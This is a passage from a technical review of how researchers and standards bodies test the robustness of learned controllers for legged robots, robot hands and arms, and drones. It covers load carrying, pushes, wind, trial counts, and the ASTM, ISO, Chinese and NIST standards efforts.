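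On the real A1, the second network updates its estimate about ten times a second, and the walking policy uses the latest estimate to choose new joint targets 100 times a second. In one trial, the experimenters threw a 5 kg bag onto the robot's back while it was walking. The body dipped and then rose again. Two of the eight numbers in the estimate changed and stayed changed, the knee torque settled at a higher level, and the rhythm of the steps returned roughly to normal.

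None of the eight numbers is a direct measure of mass. A heavy load and weak motors can both make the joints lag, and the policy may need a similar correction for both. In the simulated comparison, a version that tried to estimate the physical quantities directly succeeded in only 56.5% of episodes.

*PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the effect of a load in units of torque. The method compares each joint's motion with what a simple model of the unloaded robot predicts, and treats the mismatch as an unknown torque. It uses this estimate to offset the disturbance directly in the motor command, and also passes it to the learned policy. The estimate takes three times as long as ADAPT's basic estimator to catch up with a sudden change. It reaches 63% of a constant disturbance after one second and 95% after three, so by the end of a 0.48 s push it would have reached only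 38%.

### Load tests in 2025 and 2026

Han and colleagues tested three controllers on a real Lite3, a four-legged robot weighing 11.6 kg. All three had trained with at most 3 kg of added mass. They increased the payload until the robot could no longer finish its walk without falling. The controller without the torque estimate carried 7.5 kg and failed at 8 kg. Correcting the motor torques raised the limit to 11 kg, and also giving the policy the estimate raised it to 11.5 kg, almost the robot's own weight.

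The gain from 7.5 to 11 kg is large. The last half kilogram could easily be luck, because it is the smallest difference the test could detect and the paper doesn't report how many trials were run at each payload. Adding weight in steps also means the robot carries the heaviest loads last, when its motors are warm and its battery is lower, unless the testers allow for this.

An off-centre load is harder to carry on a narrow walkway because the robot has less room to put a foot out to the side. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) describes tests of a Go2 on beams using LOAD, a controller trained with payloads of up to 8 kg. With the payload on one side, LOAD crossed a 15 cm beam carrying 9 kg and a 10 cm beam carrying 6 kg. A comparison controller carried 6 kg across the wider beam and nothing across the narrower one. LOAD's 9 kg payload was on the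 left and its 6 kg payload was on the right, so beam width may not explain the whole difference. With the weight spread evenly, LOAD crossed the wider beam carrying 11 kg, near the manufacturer's limit.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, adapted a controller to one particular load in advance. They added 15 kg to a biped, about 80% of its weight, and collected roughly half an hour of data on the real robot with several existing policies. They used the data to correct a neural network that predicts how the robot moves, then continued training the walking policy inside that network. The adapted policy succeeded in four trials out of five, while a policy trained only with domain randomisation let the body sag and failed all five. The difference is just significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test. The method suits a robot that carries the same equipment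 every day, but it would not help one that picks up an unfamiliar parcel.

| Source | Robot | Load carried | Share of robot's mass | Loads in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | ANYmal | 10 kg | 23% | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | A1 | 12 kg | 100% | 0 to 6 kg |
| Dao and colleagues | Cassie | Two swinging 5 kg weights | About 32% | The same load |
| Wang and colleagues | Go2 | 7.5 kg, 7 cm off centre | About 50% | None |
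| Han and colleagues | Lite3 | 11.5 kg | 99% | Up to 3 kg |
| *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* | Go2 | 11 kg, on a 15 cm beam | About 73% | 0 to 8 kg |
| Dai and colleagues | Biped | 15 kg | About 80% | Adapted to this load |

A model-based controller can carry a similar load. *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) reports that an A1 carried 13.6 kg on flat ground using a controller that adjusts its model as the robot walks. That is 109% of the robot's mass and slightly more than RMA carried on the same type of robot. The robot also walked over scattered wooden blocks while its load grew from 6.5 to 9.1 kg. Quite different controllers on small four-legged robots reach their limits near the robot's own weight, so the motors probably set much of that limit.

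There is less evidence for humanoids. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* describes real box-handling trials in which the controller infers the robot's motion from recent sensor readings. *TACT-ful* (2026) demonstrates a humanoid walking with a 20 kg backpack and with a 7 kg tray, but its success rates come from simulation. With 20 kg at the pelvis, the simulated robot succeeded in about 37% of trials on difficult terrain, against 35% for a comparison policy. With 10 kg at the wrist, the rates were 65% and 50%. A robot that succeeds in only 37% of trials could still be filmed completing one walk with a backpack, although the terrain in the video may have been easier.

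### Loads that can fall off

In most of these tests the load is fixed to the robot, so it can unbalance the robot but can't fall off. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes fixed loads from a loose object, which can slide or topple, and from a stack, whose parts can also slide over one another. If the load isn't fixed, a robot can recover fully from a disturbance but still fail the test because it lost the load.

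The movement that keeps a robot from falling can topple its load. A bottle with a base 6 cm wide and its centre of mass 10 cm up starts to tip when the tray under it accelerates at more than about 2.9 m/s². A quick sideways lunge to regain balance may exceed that. One remedy is to tilt the tray into the acceleration, as a waiter does, by about 6° at 1 m/s².

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LocoWM*, trained a controller to do this on the Go2-W, a Go2 with wheels on its legs. A basic policy proposes an action. A second network then predicts the robot's tilt, rotation and acceleration over the next 100 ms, and a third uses that prediction to correct the action before the tray tilts too far. The robot has no sensor on the tray, so it can't directly detect when a bottle starts to slide.

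In hardware demonstrations, the robot carried unsecured objects over a one-sided bridge, bumps, a slope and a wave-shaped obstacle. Stacked blocks stayed upright on the slope and the wave-shaped obstacle. The robot also tilted its body as it sped up and braked on flat ground. When someone pushed the body with a pole from four directions, a bottle on the tray tilted but stayed on in every sequence shown. Zhao and colleagues do not report object masses, push forces or numbers of attempts, so the demonstrations show that the behaviour carries over to the real robot but not how reliably.

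All their success rates come from simulation. On the one-sided bridge, the robot kept its load in 98.1% of trials, compared with 9.1% under the basic policy alone. On rough ground the rates were 97.8% and 91.1%, so the benefit depended heavily on the terrain. They also mapped how the size and direction of simulated pushes affected load retention.

A further simulation used a G1 humanoid holding a tray in both hands with an object on it, a task from *SteadyTray* (2026), which also includes trials on a real G1. A trial failed if the object dropped below 0.7 m or tilted by more than about 40°. When a push hit the robot, the basic walking policy kept the object safe in 12.5% of trials. Zhao and colleagues' reconstruction of the *SteadyTray* method did so in 80.9%, and LocoWM in 82.8%.

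A tester can also push the load itself. In *Feeling Through the Load* (2026), a Go2 carrying an unrestrained payload estimates this force and yields to it, so a person can steer the robot by pushing its load. Friction limits how much of the push reaches the robot. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 5 kg box transmits at most about 25 N before it slides, so a harder push tests the box's grip more than the robot's balance.

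### Does load tolerance predict push tolerance?

A load reveals problems that a short push can miss, such as a steady drift, a sagging body or a motor at its torque limit. But in most load tests the weight is on the robot before it starts walking, so the controller has time to adjust. A 0.1 s shove ends after one update of RMA's load estimate. There is therefore little reason to expect a robot that carries loads well to withstand shoves well.

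A long, steady push is more like a load. A sideways force of 20 N at a height of 30 cm produces a turning effect of 6 N·m about the feet, while 2.5 kg placed 7 cm off centre produces 1.7 N·m. Wang and colleagues tested the same three controllers with loads on the real robot and with forces in simulation. They started the force at 10 N and raised it by 5 N every 5 s until the robot fell.

| Controller | Largest off-centre load (real robot) | Largest force along the body, each way (simulated) | Largest sideways force (simulated) |
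|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no mass variation | Failed at 2.5 kg | 60 N and 50 N | 20 N |
| Learned, with mass variation and stronger pushes | 2.5 kg | 60 N and 40 N | 25 N |
| Learned plus conventional | 7.5 kg, the most tested | 105 N and 75 N | 40 N |

The combined controller was clearly best at both carrying loads and withstanding forces. Between the two purely learned controllers, the broader training improved load carrying but worsened one of the three force limits. The first controller withstood 20 N from the side in simulation, yet fell on the real robot under a load with less than a third of that force's turning effect. Either the simulation overestimated how much sideways force the controller could withstand, or the added weight caused problems beyond its turning effect.

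Simulations by Han and colleagues show more clearly that a controller can handle added mass well but recover slowly from a push. They compared four controllers by their speed error under an 11 kg load and by their recovery time after a sideways push of 80 N for 0.48 s. The full PACE controller came first in both. HIMLOCO, an existing method that infers conditions from the robot's own response, had the second-lowest speed error under load, at 0.246 m/s, but the slowest recovery, at 300 ms. The controller without the torque estimate had almost twice HIMLOCO's error under load, at 0.476 m/s, but recovered in 204 ms. Three of the controllers also carried loads on the real Lite3, and their ranking by load limit matches their ranking by recovery time, but these three did not include HIMLOCO, the exception in simulation. The recovery times also come from a single push in one direction.

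The simulations of Cassie show the same pattern. The policy trained on every load completed 91% of command sequences with the loose box, compared with 71% for the box specialist. But while carrying the box, it withstood 0.2 s pushes averaging 206 N, compared with 236 N for the specialist. In *HWC-Loco* (2025), however, the same humanoid controller performed best in simulation under both outside forces and added payloads. A much better controller may well score higher on both kinds of test, but a load test is a poor way to rank controllers of similar ability for push recovery.

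Even for a single controller, the push limit changes with the load. Cassie's basic policy, which had never trained with a load, withstood an average of 169 N when unloaded, 214 N with the box on its tray and 95 N with the swinging weights. Dao and colleagues suggest that some loads help because Cassie has so little inertia to resist twisting. A push limit measured on an unloaded robot could therefore be too low or far too high for the same robot carrying a load. In each of these comparisons of controllers, researchers ran at least one of the two tests only in simulation. A sandbag and a timed hanging weight would be enough to run both tests on a real robot.

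## Perturbing robot hands, arms and drones

A walking robot that fails a push test usually falls over, which is easy to see and count. A robot arm on a fixed base can't fall, but it can drop an object, miss a target or run out of time. A drone can crash or stray from its path. Testers therefore need other scores for arms and drones. Some of these failures are minor enough to repeat thousands of times.

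### A glove, some straps and a plush giraffe

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a learned controller that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube with one human-like hand. The controller was trained in simulation with domain randomisation, and the ranges widened each time it performed well enough on the current ones. By the end of training, the simulated cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 g.

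The researchers disturbed the real hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, which changed its friction and shape. They also tied fingers together with straps and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. In another test they covered the hand and cube with a blanket, which mainly tested the cameras. The hand still managed several face turns and flips of the whole cube under each condition, but the researchers filmed these tests without scoring them.

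The scored hardware trials included no deliberate disturbance. The hand had to complete 43 steps (26 face turns and 17 flips), and a trial ended early if it dropped the cube or spent 128 s on one step. The best network averaged 26.8 steps over ten trials and completed all 43 in two of them. The share of cubes finished would be a poor measure of a perturbation's effect, because it is only 20% without any disturbance. The number of steps completed is a better measure, but the averages are so uncertain that, with ten trials per condition, a glove would have to reduce the hand's average by about half before the difference was clear.

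A perturbation test also needs fresh undisturbed trials for comparison. On a simpler task, turning a block, the researchers reran a network from an earlier study. Its average dropped from 18.8 successes in a row to 4.0, presumably because the set-up had changed.

### Recovery after a memory reset

OpenAI measured recovery only in simulation. The researchers ran 10,000 trials of 50 cube flips and perturbed the simulated hand after the 10th and 30th flips, in one of three ways:

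- They erased the network's memory and left the physics alone.
- They drew new values for the randomised physics and left the memory alone.
- They disabled a random finger joint.

They timed every flip and recorded where failures occurred. In undisturbed trials the first flip was the slowest, and later ones settled at about 4 s, roughly 1.6 s faster. The network's weights don't change during a trial, so any learning must come from its memory of recent events. Erasing that memory slowed the next flips, and then they sped up again. Failures stayed close to zero, and the slowdown was much smaller than at the start of a trial because the cube was already sitting well in the hand.

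Changing the physics caused a similar slowdown but more failures, probably because the network's actions were still suited to the old physics. Disabling a joint sharply increased failures, which then gradually declined, but the hand never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the start.

The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. If shorter trials were included, those under difficult simulated conditions would drop out along the way, and the resulting change in the average would look like adaptation. The researchers plot the failure rate separately.

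They also trained a small network to predict the cube's size and mass from the controller's memory. It was right about whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, but about whether it was heavier or lighter only 50 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The hand flips a Rubik's cube slowly, so mass may not matter much. The block-turning controller, which tossed its block around, stored more information about mass. A heavier object is therefore a harder test for some tasks than for others.

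### A puck on a packet of crisps

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) tested a learned controller on a real robot arm that pushed a 0.2 kg puck across a table. A trial succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of its target. They also ran trials with a packet of crisps stuck to the bottom of the puck, which reduced the friction and changed how the puck touched the table. The success rate was 91% with the packet and 89% without it.

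The plain puck had 28 trials and the puck with the packet had about 50, judging by the stated margin of error. With that many trials, the packet could still have lowered the true rate by as much as 12 percentage points. The packet also barely changed the mass, since a small one weighs about 30 g, which leaves the puck well inside its training range of 0.1 to 0.4 kg.

Peng and colleagues also tested the effect of removing variation from the training. On the ordinary puck, the success rate dropped to 64% when the masses of the arm's parts stayed fixed in training and to 48% when the puck's friction did. It dropped to 29% when the time between actions was fixed and to 25% when sensor noise was left out. For this arm, delays and noisy sensors seem to have been a bigger problem than an unexpected mass.

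### A second arm that snatches

Most learned adversaries act only in simulation. Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, built one that attacked a real robot's grasp. One arm of a two-armed Baxter robot picked up an object, using a network that chose the grasp from a camera image. If the grasp succeeded, a second network chose an attack:

- **Shaking.** The grasping arm shook the object back and forth twice a second, moving it 25 mm each way. The network chose among 15 combinations of wrist position and direction.
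- **Snatching.** The other arm pushed its gripper onto the object, took hold and pulled. The network chose among 36 combinations of place and angle.

The shake reaches a peak acceleration of about 4 m/s², or 0.4 times gravity, which is fairly gentle. To give the adversary a chance, the researchers reduced the gripping force from 35 N to 7 N during training. Each network learned from the outcome. The target for a successful grasp was

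1 − α·p

where p is the predicted chance that the best attack would dislodge the object and α is a weight. An easily broken grasp therefore counted as a partial failure.

In the shaking phase, about 2,400 of 9,000 attempted grasps succeeded, and the adversary broke about 500 of those 2,400. In the snatching phase, it broke about 200 of 700 successful grasps. The two attacks can't be ranked by these rates, because the numbers are rounded and both networks were still learning.

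For the final test, the robot tried to lift each of ten unfamiliar objects ten times:

| Training | Weak grip | Full grip, rubber pads and a wider search for grasps |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

A lift succeeded if the object rose 30 cm. No adversary disturbed the object during the lift, so the scores show that training against an adversary improved ordinary grasping, but they don't measure how well the finished controller resists snatching. Extra data can't explain the gain, because the controller trained without an adversary had more examples.

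The small number of objects is a bigger worry. With the full grip, the snatch-trained controller did better on five objects, equally well on four and worse on one, a hand tool that it lifted six times instead of ten. If each object counts as one observation, the average gain isn't statistically significant.

Pinto and colleagues could run about 3,000 attacks because dropping a toy does no harm, but few laboratories would let a second robot try to knock over a humanoid that often.

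### Manipulation tests since 2025

Recent tests on real hands and arms rarely measure the disturbance. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), testers dragged a robot's fingers off a screwdriver and turned it backwards. In *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* (2026), a push moved an arm away as it reached for a spray bottle, and another disturbance broke its grasp on a toy sloth. The robots recovered in each case, but these are individual examples, not success rates.

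In *RL-100* (2025), the robot folded a towel in 90% of trials when people pulled or dragged the cloth, and folded a box in 100% of trials when people dragged, pushed and tapped it. Another laboratory would struggle to repeat the same disturbances, as with hand pushes on walking robots.

Placing a weight on the object is easier to repeat. In *RobustDexGrasp* (2025), testers put a 250 g weight at a random spot on an object that a real robot hand was already holding, which added a downward force of 2.5 N. The success rate fell less with the paper's method than with an older one. Heavier objects were more vulnerable under both methods because the finger motors were closer to their torque limits.

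*Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026) gives the clearest measurements of pulls, taken on a humanoid holding its hands in a set position. Two baseline controllers each withstood eight out of ten pulls of 40 to 60 N on the torso. Against pulls of only 20 to 40 N on the hand, one succeeded once in ten trials and the other five times. The new controller succeeded in all ten trials at that force and in all ten at 50 to 70 N. The difference between the new controller and the better baseline at 20 to 40 N is just significant at the 5% level. The baselines' results also show that success against pulls on the torso is a poor guide to success against pulls on the hand.

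The success rate also depends on which trials are counted. *HiFun* (2026) sets 20 perturbation trials per task for a robot hand, including one in which the drill chuck it is loosening is tightened again. Some of the trials only vary the object's starting position, so a single success rate combines recovering from a disturbance with handling an unfamiliar starting position.

In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a simulated comparison of ten controllers for robot arms, making the arm lose its grip lowered the success rate by 1.6 percentage points over all trials, but by 4.9 points over those in which the arm was holding a block. Pushing the arm lowered the rate by 4.2 points over all trials. The push instantly moves the arm to a new position at zero speed, so the arm has no momentum to absorb, and a real shove could be harder to handle.

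Large changes in object mass are also easier to test in simulation. In *PiHand* (2026), quadrupling the objects' mass cut one method's success rate by 11.7% of its original value and two others' by 52.8% and 67.2%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences between the first method and the other two are large.

### What limits a drone

A quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) has no feet, so the capture point doesn't apply. It resists a sideways force by tilting, and its limit depends on thrust. If its maximum thrust is r times its weight, the largest steady sideways force it can resist without losing height is

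F = mg√(r² − 1)

A drone whose maximum thrust is 1.9 times its weight (r = 1.9) can hold its position against a steady sideways push of up to 1.6 times its weight, while the 35 kg example humanoid can lean against only 0.14 times its own. The drone's figure is an upper bound because propellers at full power have no spare thrust for steering. Adding 25% to the drone's mass lowers the limit to 1.4 times its original weight. An off-centre load also makes some propellers work harder than others.

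Vaidya and Keshavan (2025), in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a 39 g drone with r = 1.9. The drone followed four paths, ten times each, in calm air, in gusts of up to 2.5 m/s and with a 5 g weight swinging from a 25 cm cable. Its root-mean-square distance from the path averaged 4.5 cm in calm air and 5.7 cm under either disturbance. The swinging weight raised this error from 5.1 to 8.4 cm on the fastest path, but added less than 1 cm on the other three.

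Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well a similar drone held its position with extra mass. Their adaptive controller estimates outside forces from recent motion and motor commands. With 25% more mass at the centre, the adaptive controller's position error rose from 2.4 to 3.0 cm. A controller trained without disturbances let the drone sag, and its error rose from 7.4 to 16 cm. With 11% more mass at the end of one arm, the error was 3.9 cm for the adaptive controller and 8.9 cm for the other.

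A third controller, trained with domain randomisation but no force estimate, shook so badly without any load that the researchers withdrew it. They conclude that drones need active adaptation. But the controller was trained with forces of up to about a third of the drone's weight along each axis, and that range may have been too wide.

The adaptive controller also flew figures of eight with a 4.7 g weight on a thread about 4 cm long. Its error rose from 5.5 cm on a 15 s lap to 14.1 cm on a 3 s lap. Without unloaded laps at the same speeds, it is unclear how much of that increase came from the weight. The weight would swing freely about two and a half times a second. Vaidya and Keshavan's weight had a similar mass but would swing about once a second, so it disturbs a drone differently.

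### Pokes, mixed propellers and wind

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used one small network to fly ten different drones, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. The network adapts to each drone as it flies. When they hit a hovering drone from below with a tool, it tipped past 90° and lost height but recovered. When they rested the tool on top of a drone, the drone soon returned to its original height. A drone also stayed stable after they replaced one, two or three of its two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones, although every drone in training had four identical propellers.

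In a test similar to a throw, a pilot accelerated a drone to 4.5 m/s before the network took over and brought it back under control. Outdoors, a larger drone flew in wind of about 7 m/s with gusts of up to 10 m/s. It could hover while carrying 1.2 kg of water bottles, roughly its own weight, and follow a path with half that load.

Eschmann and colleagues mostly show these disturbances on video. The position errors they report come from undisturbed flights, with an average of 20 cm on a figure of eight lasting 5.5 s. That is over four times Vaidya and Keshavan's error in calm air, but the paths differed and the *RAPTOR* network received no information about the path ahead. A fair measure of robustness is how much a disturbance increases the error on the same path.

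Fans make wind easier to repeat if testers measure the airspeed. *GustPilot* (2026) describes flying a 50 g drone through fan-driven wind of up to 7 m/s. Drag grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so a 7 m/s wind pushes about eight times as hard as a 2.5 m/s wind.

Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, measured recovery time directly. Their drone has reversible propellers and starts on the ground, upright or upside down. It counts as recovered once it stays within 10 cm of the target height and 50 cm horizontally of the target position for half a second.

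| Source | Task | Undisturbed | In wind | With added mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and Keshavan | Follow a path | 4.5 cm error | 5.7 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Saj and colleagues | Hold position | 2.4 cm error | Not tested | 3.0 cm (central), 3.9 cm (off centre) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Take off from any position and hover | 10/10, in 1.29 s | 8/10, in 1.24 s | 8/10, in 1.43 s |

### Drops, delays and position errors

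The average recovery time for the drone in the last row excludes the two trials that ended in a crash, which may be why the drone seems to recover faster in wind than in still air.

Crashes and dropped objects matter most to users, but each trial shows only whether the robot failed. With added mass, Zhao and colleagues' controller succeeded in eight of ten trials, and a version with a simpler motor controller succeeded in four of ten. Two equally good controllers would differ by at least that much 17% of the time. Differences in position error take fewer trials to detect. On Vaidya and Keshavan's fastest path, repeated runs varied by only 2 or 3 mm, so ten runs were more than enough to detect an increase of 33 mm.

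Average position error is a good measure of how a drone handles a constant load but a poor measure of how it handles a poke. A poke that throws a drone 50 cm off course for one second of an otherwise perfect one-minute flight raises the average error from zero to only about 6.5 cm. The largest error and the height lost would be more useful measures for pokes.

### The cost of a crash

A 35 g drone that falls 2 m hits the floor with about 0.7 J of energy. For the 35 kg example humanoid, a fall that lowers its centre of mass by half a metre releases about 170 J. The five smallest drones in *RAPTOR* cost between $49 and $480 each, and four of them have propeller guards. Eschmann and colleagues flew these five too fast to follow a path well. They were more cautious with some of the others, especially the larger ones, to avoid crashes.

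Testing large drones to failure is riskier than testing small ones. At 10 m/s, a 2.4 kg drone has 120 J of kinetic energy, and its propellers may be bare. A humanoid can walk while attached to an overhead rail by a slack safety rope, as Digit did in the ram tests, but a slack rope can get caught in a drone's propellers.

Testing a small drone in place of a large one doesn't solve this, because small drones can right themselves faster. Vaidya and Keshavan use the approximation that a drone's mass grows with the cube of its arm length and its rotational inertia with the fifth power. If thrust grows in proportion to weight, a drone six times as wide has one-sixth of the angular acceleration, so it takes about 2.4 times as long to turn upright and falls about six times as far while doing so. A poke that makes a palm-sized drone drop 30 cm would make the larger one drop about 1.8 m.

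## Push and load tests in standards

Every laboratory so far has chosen its own pushes, loads and definition of recovery. This is workable for research, but a factory choosing between two humanoids needs comparable scores, and several committees are working on standards to provide them. A performance standard describes how to measure something, while other standards set minimum scores or safety requirements, so the meaning of a certificate depends on which kind of standard it is based on.

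### ASTM's draft push test

The project that deals most directly with pushes belongs to ASTM International, an American standards organisation. It opened work item WK86916 on 22 June 2023 because there was no standard in this area, according to the entry, ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023). Engineers use "disturbance rejection" to mean carrying on despite a push. The technical contact is Bowen Weng, who also led the ram tests on Digit. In an ASTM announcement (2023), Weng defined the stability to be measured as "walking without falling-over" and called the proposal a starting point.

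Progress since then has been slow. In September 2025, ASTM's Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems listed no active standards and only this proposal. In February 2026, the work item's entry still showed no ballot, the vote in which members approve or reject a draft.

The pendulum test of the Go2 already followed a draft ASTM method, but it scored the robot's displacement instead of counting falls, which departs from Weng's 2023 definition. The committee still has to decide whether a certificate should show that a robot stays upright or that it stays in place.

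### ISO 18646-5 and the question of loads

On 24 July 2026, the International Organization for Standardization approved ISO 18646-5, a standard on the locomotion of legged robots. According to its scope (ISO, 2026), the standard describes how to specify and evaluate locomotion performance, mainly for complete machines. A buyer could use it to check a delivered robot. The scope excludes using the standard to verify or validate safety requirements, so a good result is not evidence that the robot is safe to work beside.

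It is unclear whether the standard includes a push test, because the scope doesn't list the individual tests. Chinese experts led the drafting, and a report by the state broadcaster, CCTV (2026), *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, mentions stairs, slopes, obstacles and task completion, but no pushes. Qiao Bo, who convenes ISO's study group on legged robots, mentioned impacts in an interview with *Economic Daily* (经济日报, 2026), *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”*. That doesn't confirm a push test, because Qiao listed resisting impacts, along with walking on flat ground and climbing, as an example of why legged robots are hard to evaluate.

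Even if the ISO standard includes a push test, manufacturers may be free to skip it. The abstract of the final draft does not specify which kinds of performance to test for a given type of robot. If so, a manufacturer could report walking speed and leave out a poor result against pushes.

The standards are a little clearer about loads. An earlier scope note for *BS ISO 18646-5*, published by the British standards body BSI, allows the same test procedure with or without a load, but the published standard's scope no longer includes that sentence. Allowing a load during a walking test also falls far short of a load test, which would have to specify the load's mass and position and how to increase the mass. Without those details, "tested with a load" would mean little on a certificate, since a small sideways shift of the load can make a robot fall.

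*Economic Daily* reports that the World Humanoid Robot Games adopted the methods for scoring and refereeing, and that China's CR certification scheme for robots uses some of the standard's measures. Qiao hopes that data will replace judging robots by feel and from videos. The newspaper also reports that the project team has applied for international patents on the core test techniques and equipment, which could matter to a laboratory that wants to build its own apparatus.

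### China's minimum figures

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements and the sixth covers a simulated test platform. E Lei is head of standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part. E told *Beijing Daily* (北京日报, 2026, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*) that the figures are minimum requirements, not upper limits.

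| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Updates of the robot's own joint and posture readings | At least 200 per second |
| Time to compute a whole-body movement | At most 20 ms |
| Cycle of the joint motor controller | At most 1 ms (recommended) |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded, on flat ground | At least 1 m/s |
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s (recommended) |
| Weight moved to a set place | At least 15 kg (recommended) |
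| Success in grasping with one arm | 90% for rigid objects, 85% for soft or fragile ones |

The interview mentions no push test, and none of these figures could replace one. The timing limits come closest, since a slow controller reacts late. If each of the three stages waits a full cycle, the total delay is 26 ms. In that time the capture point of the 35 kg example robot moves about 10% further from its centre of pressure, so the largest push it can take without stepping drops from 13 to about 12 N·s. A robot that meets the timing limits therefore loses little push resistance to delay, but its controller may still respond badly. Many learned controllers set new joint targets 50 times a second, which would just meet the 20 ms limit if each network update counts as a whole-body computation.

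The speed limit near people makes sense mechanically. If a 35 kg robot walks into a standing 70 kg person at 0.5 m/s and the two move on together, the person receives an impulse of about 12 N·s, slightly less than the about 14 N·s an average adult can absorb without taking a step. A heavier robot moving at the same speed would deliver a larger impulse.

A person may also walk into the robot while it is standing still. By the same estimate, a 70 kg person walking at 1.4 m/s delivers about 33 N·s, two and a half times what the robot can take without stepping. Limiting the robot's own speed does not reduce this impulse, so a robot meant to withstand ordinary collisions in a corridor also needs a push test.

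The 15 kg task challenges a robot's balance. If the example robot holds the weight 30 cm in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves 9 cm forward, leaving only 1 cm of forward margin unless the robot leans back. However, the robot picks up the load deliberately, so its software can prepare, unlike in most load tests on walking robots.

### Safety standards without a public stability test

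ISO's safety project for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Cutting the power in an emergency may make such a robot fall on someone, a problem that an arm bolted to the floor doesn't have. In June 2026, ISO was consulting on a committee draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. A European project to adopt the standard, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* (2026), began on 9 January 2026.

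The public abstract describes which robots and hazards the draft covers, but not how to test stability. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it would not cover a humanoid that only walks under joystick control, even though researchers often run push tests that way. It also excludes homes and any workplace open to the public.

For home robots, the abstract refers to ISO 13482. A companion document on test methods, ISO/TR 23482-1 (2020), already includes tests of stability and contact force, according to ISO's summary. Some of the stability tests are static. These suit a robot on a wide wheeled base, but a humanoid that can stand still may fall when pushed.

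A study group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has proposed a more demanding framework. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, it calls for measurable stability metrics and test methods for robots that balance actively, including how they respond to a fall. The group spent 18 months on its report, which Prather, a director at ASTM, describes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* as a roadmap for other committees rather than a standard. The choice of metric is therefore left to others. Prather also points to gaps in ISO 10218, the existing safety standard for industrial robots.

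### Choosing the push

Researchers who have built push machines disagree about what to hold constant. Weng and colleagues chose the ram's momentum before contact, the DYSTURBANCE team chose energy and impulse, and van Marum and colleagues chose the force and duration of a pull.

Momentum before contact is the easiest measure of a blow to standardise, because a laboratory can calibrate the striking machine without a robot. It doesn't adequately describe a sustained push, such as a person leaning on the robot, where force and duration matter. A standard probably needs both kinds of test, because short blows alone might have missed the weakness that half-second pulls exposed in Digit's first learned controllers.

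RoboCup's push-recovery contest scores robots on the pendulum's starting distance and its mass relative to the robot's, and these two quantities are well chosen. A pendulum of length L, pulled back a straight-line distance d from its lowest point, reaches the bottom at a speed of d√(g/L). If the pendulum has mass M and stops dead when it hits a robot of mass m, the robot's speed changes by

Δv = (M/m)·d·√(g/L)

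For pendulums of the same length, the change in speed therefore depends on how far the weight is pulled back and the ratio of its mass to the robot's. A 3 kg weight on a 1 m pendulum, pulled back 50 cm, would change the example robot's speed by 0.13 m/s, about a third of the change it can withstand without stepping. Distance and mass ratio are a fair basis for ranking robots in a contest, but a safety certificate would still need to state the impulse itself.

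The timing of the push within the stride is harder to agree on. Weng and colleagues left it to chance, but a standard that doesn't specify timing would let a manufacturer choose the moment when the robot best withstands a push. Spacing the pushes evenly over the stride would prevent this and cover the stride in fewer trials than random timing. The laboratory should time the pushes with its own camera or force plate so that it doesn't depend on signals from the manufacturer's software.

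### Setting a pass mark

ISO 18646-5 covers measurement, while the Chinese standards set minimums. The US standards agency NIST has also proposed a minimum benchmark. *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) describes it as a small set of walking and handling tasks that represent the least a commercial humanoid should be able to do. NIST wants to build it from test methods that are already standardised, which would presumably rule out ASTM's unfinished method.

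A standard that sets a minimum success rate must also set a minimum number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that a robot survives at least 90% of pushes of a given size, a laboratory needs 29 pushes without a fall, or 46 with at most one. Even a robot that survives 95% of pushes has only a 23% chance of surviving 29 in a row, so its manufacturer will want to repeat the test. Unlimited retakes would make the test unreliable, because a robot whose true rate is exactly 90% has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten. A push standard therefore has to limit retakes or count all the trials together.

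### Retesting after a software update

A certificate for a mechanical product can usually stay valid for years because the product changes slowly, but a learned controller can change overnight. Retraining stopped Digit's falls in the hanging-weight tests, but an update meant only to make the robot walk faster could just as easily cause falls.

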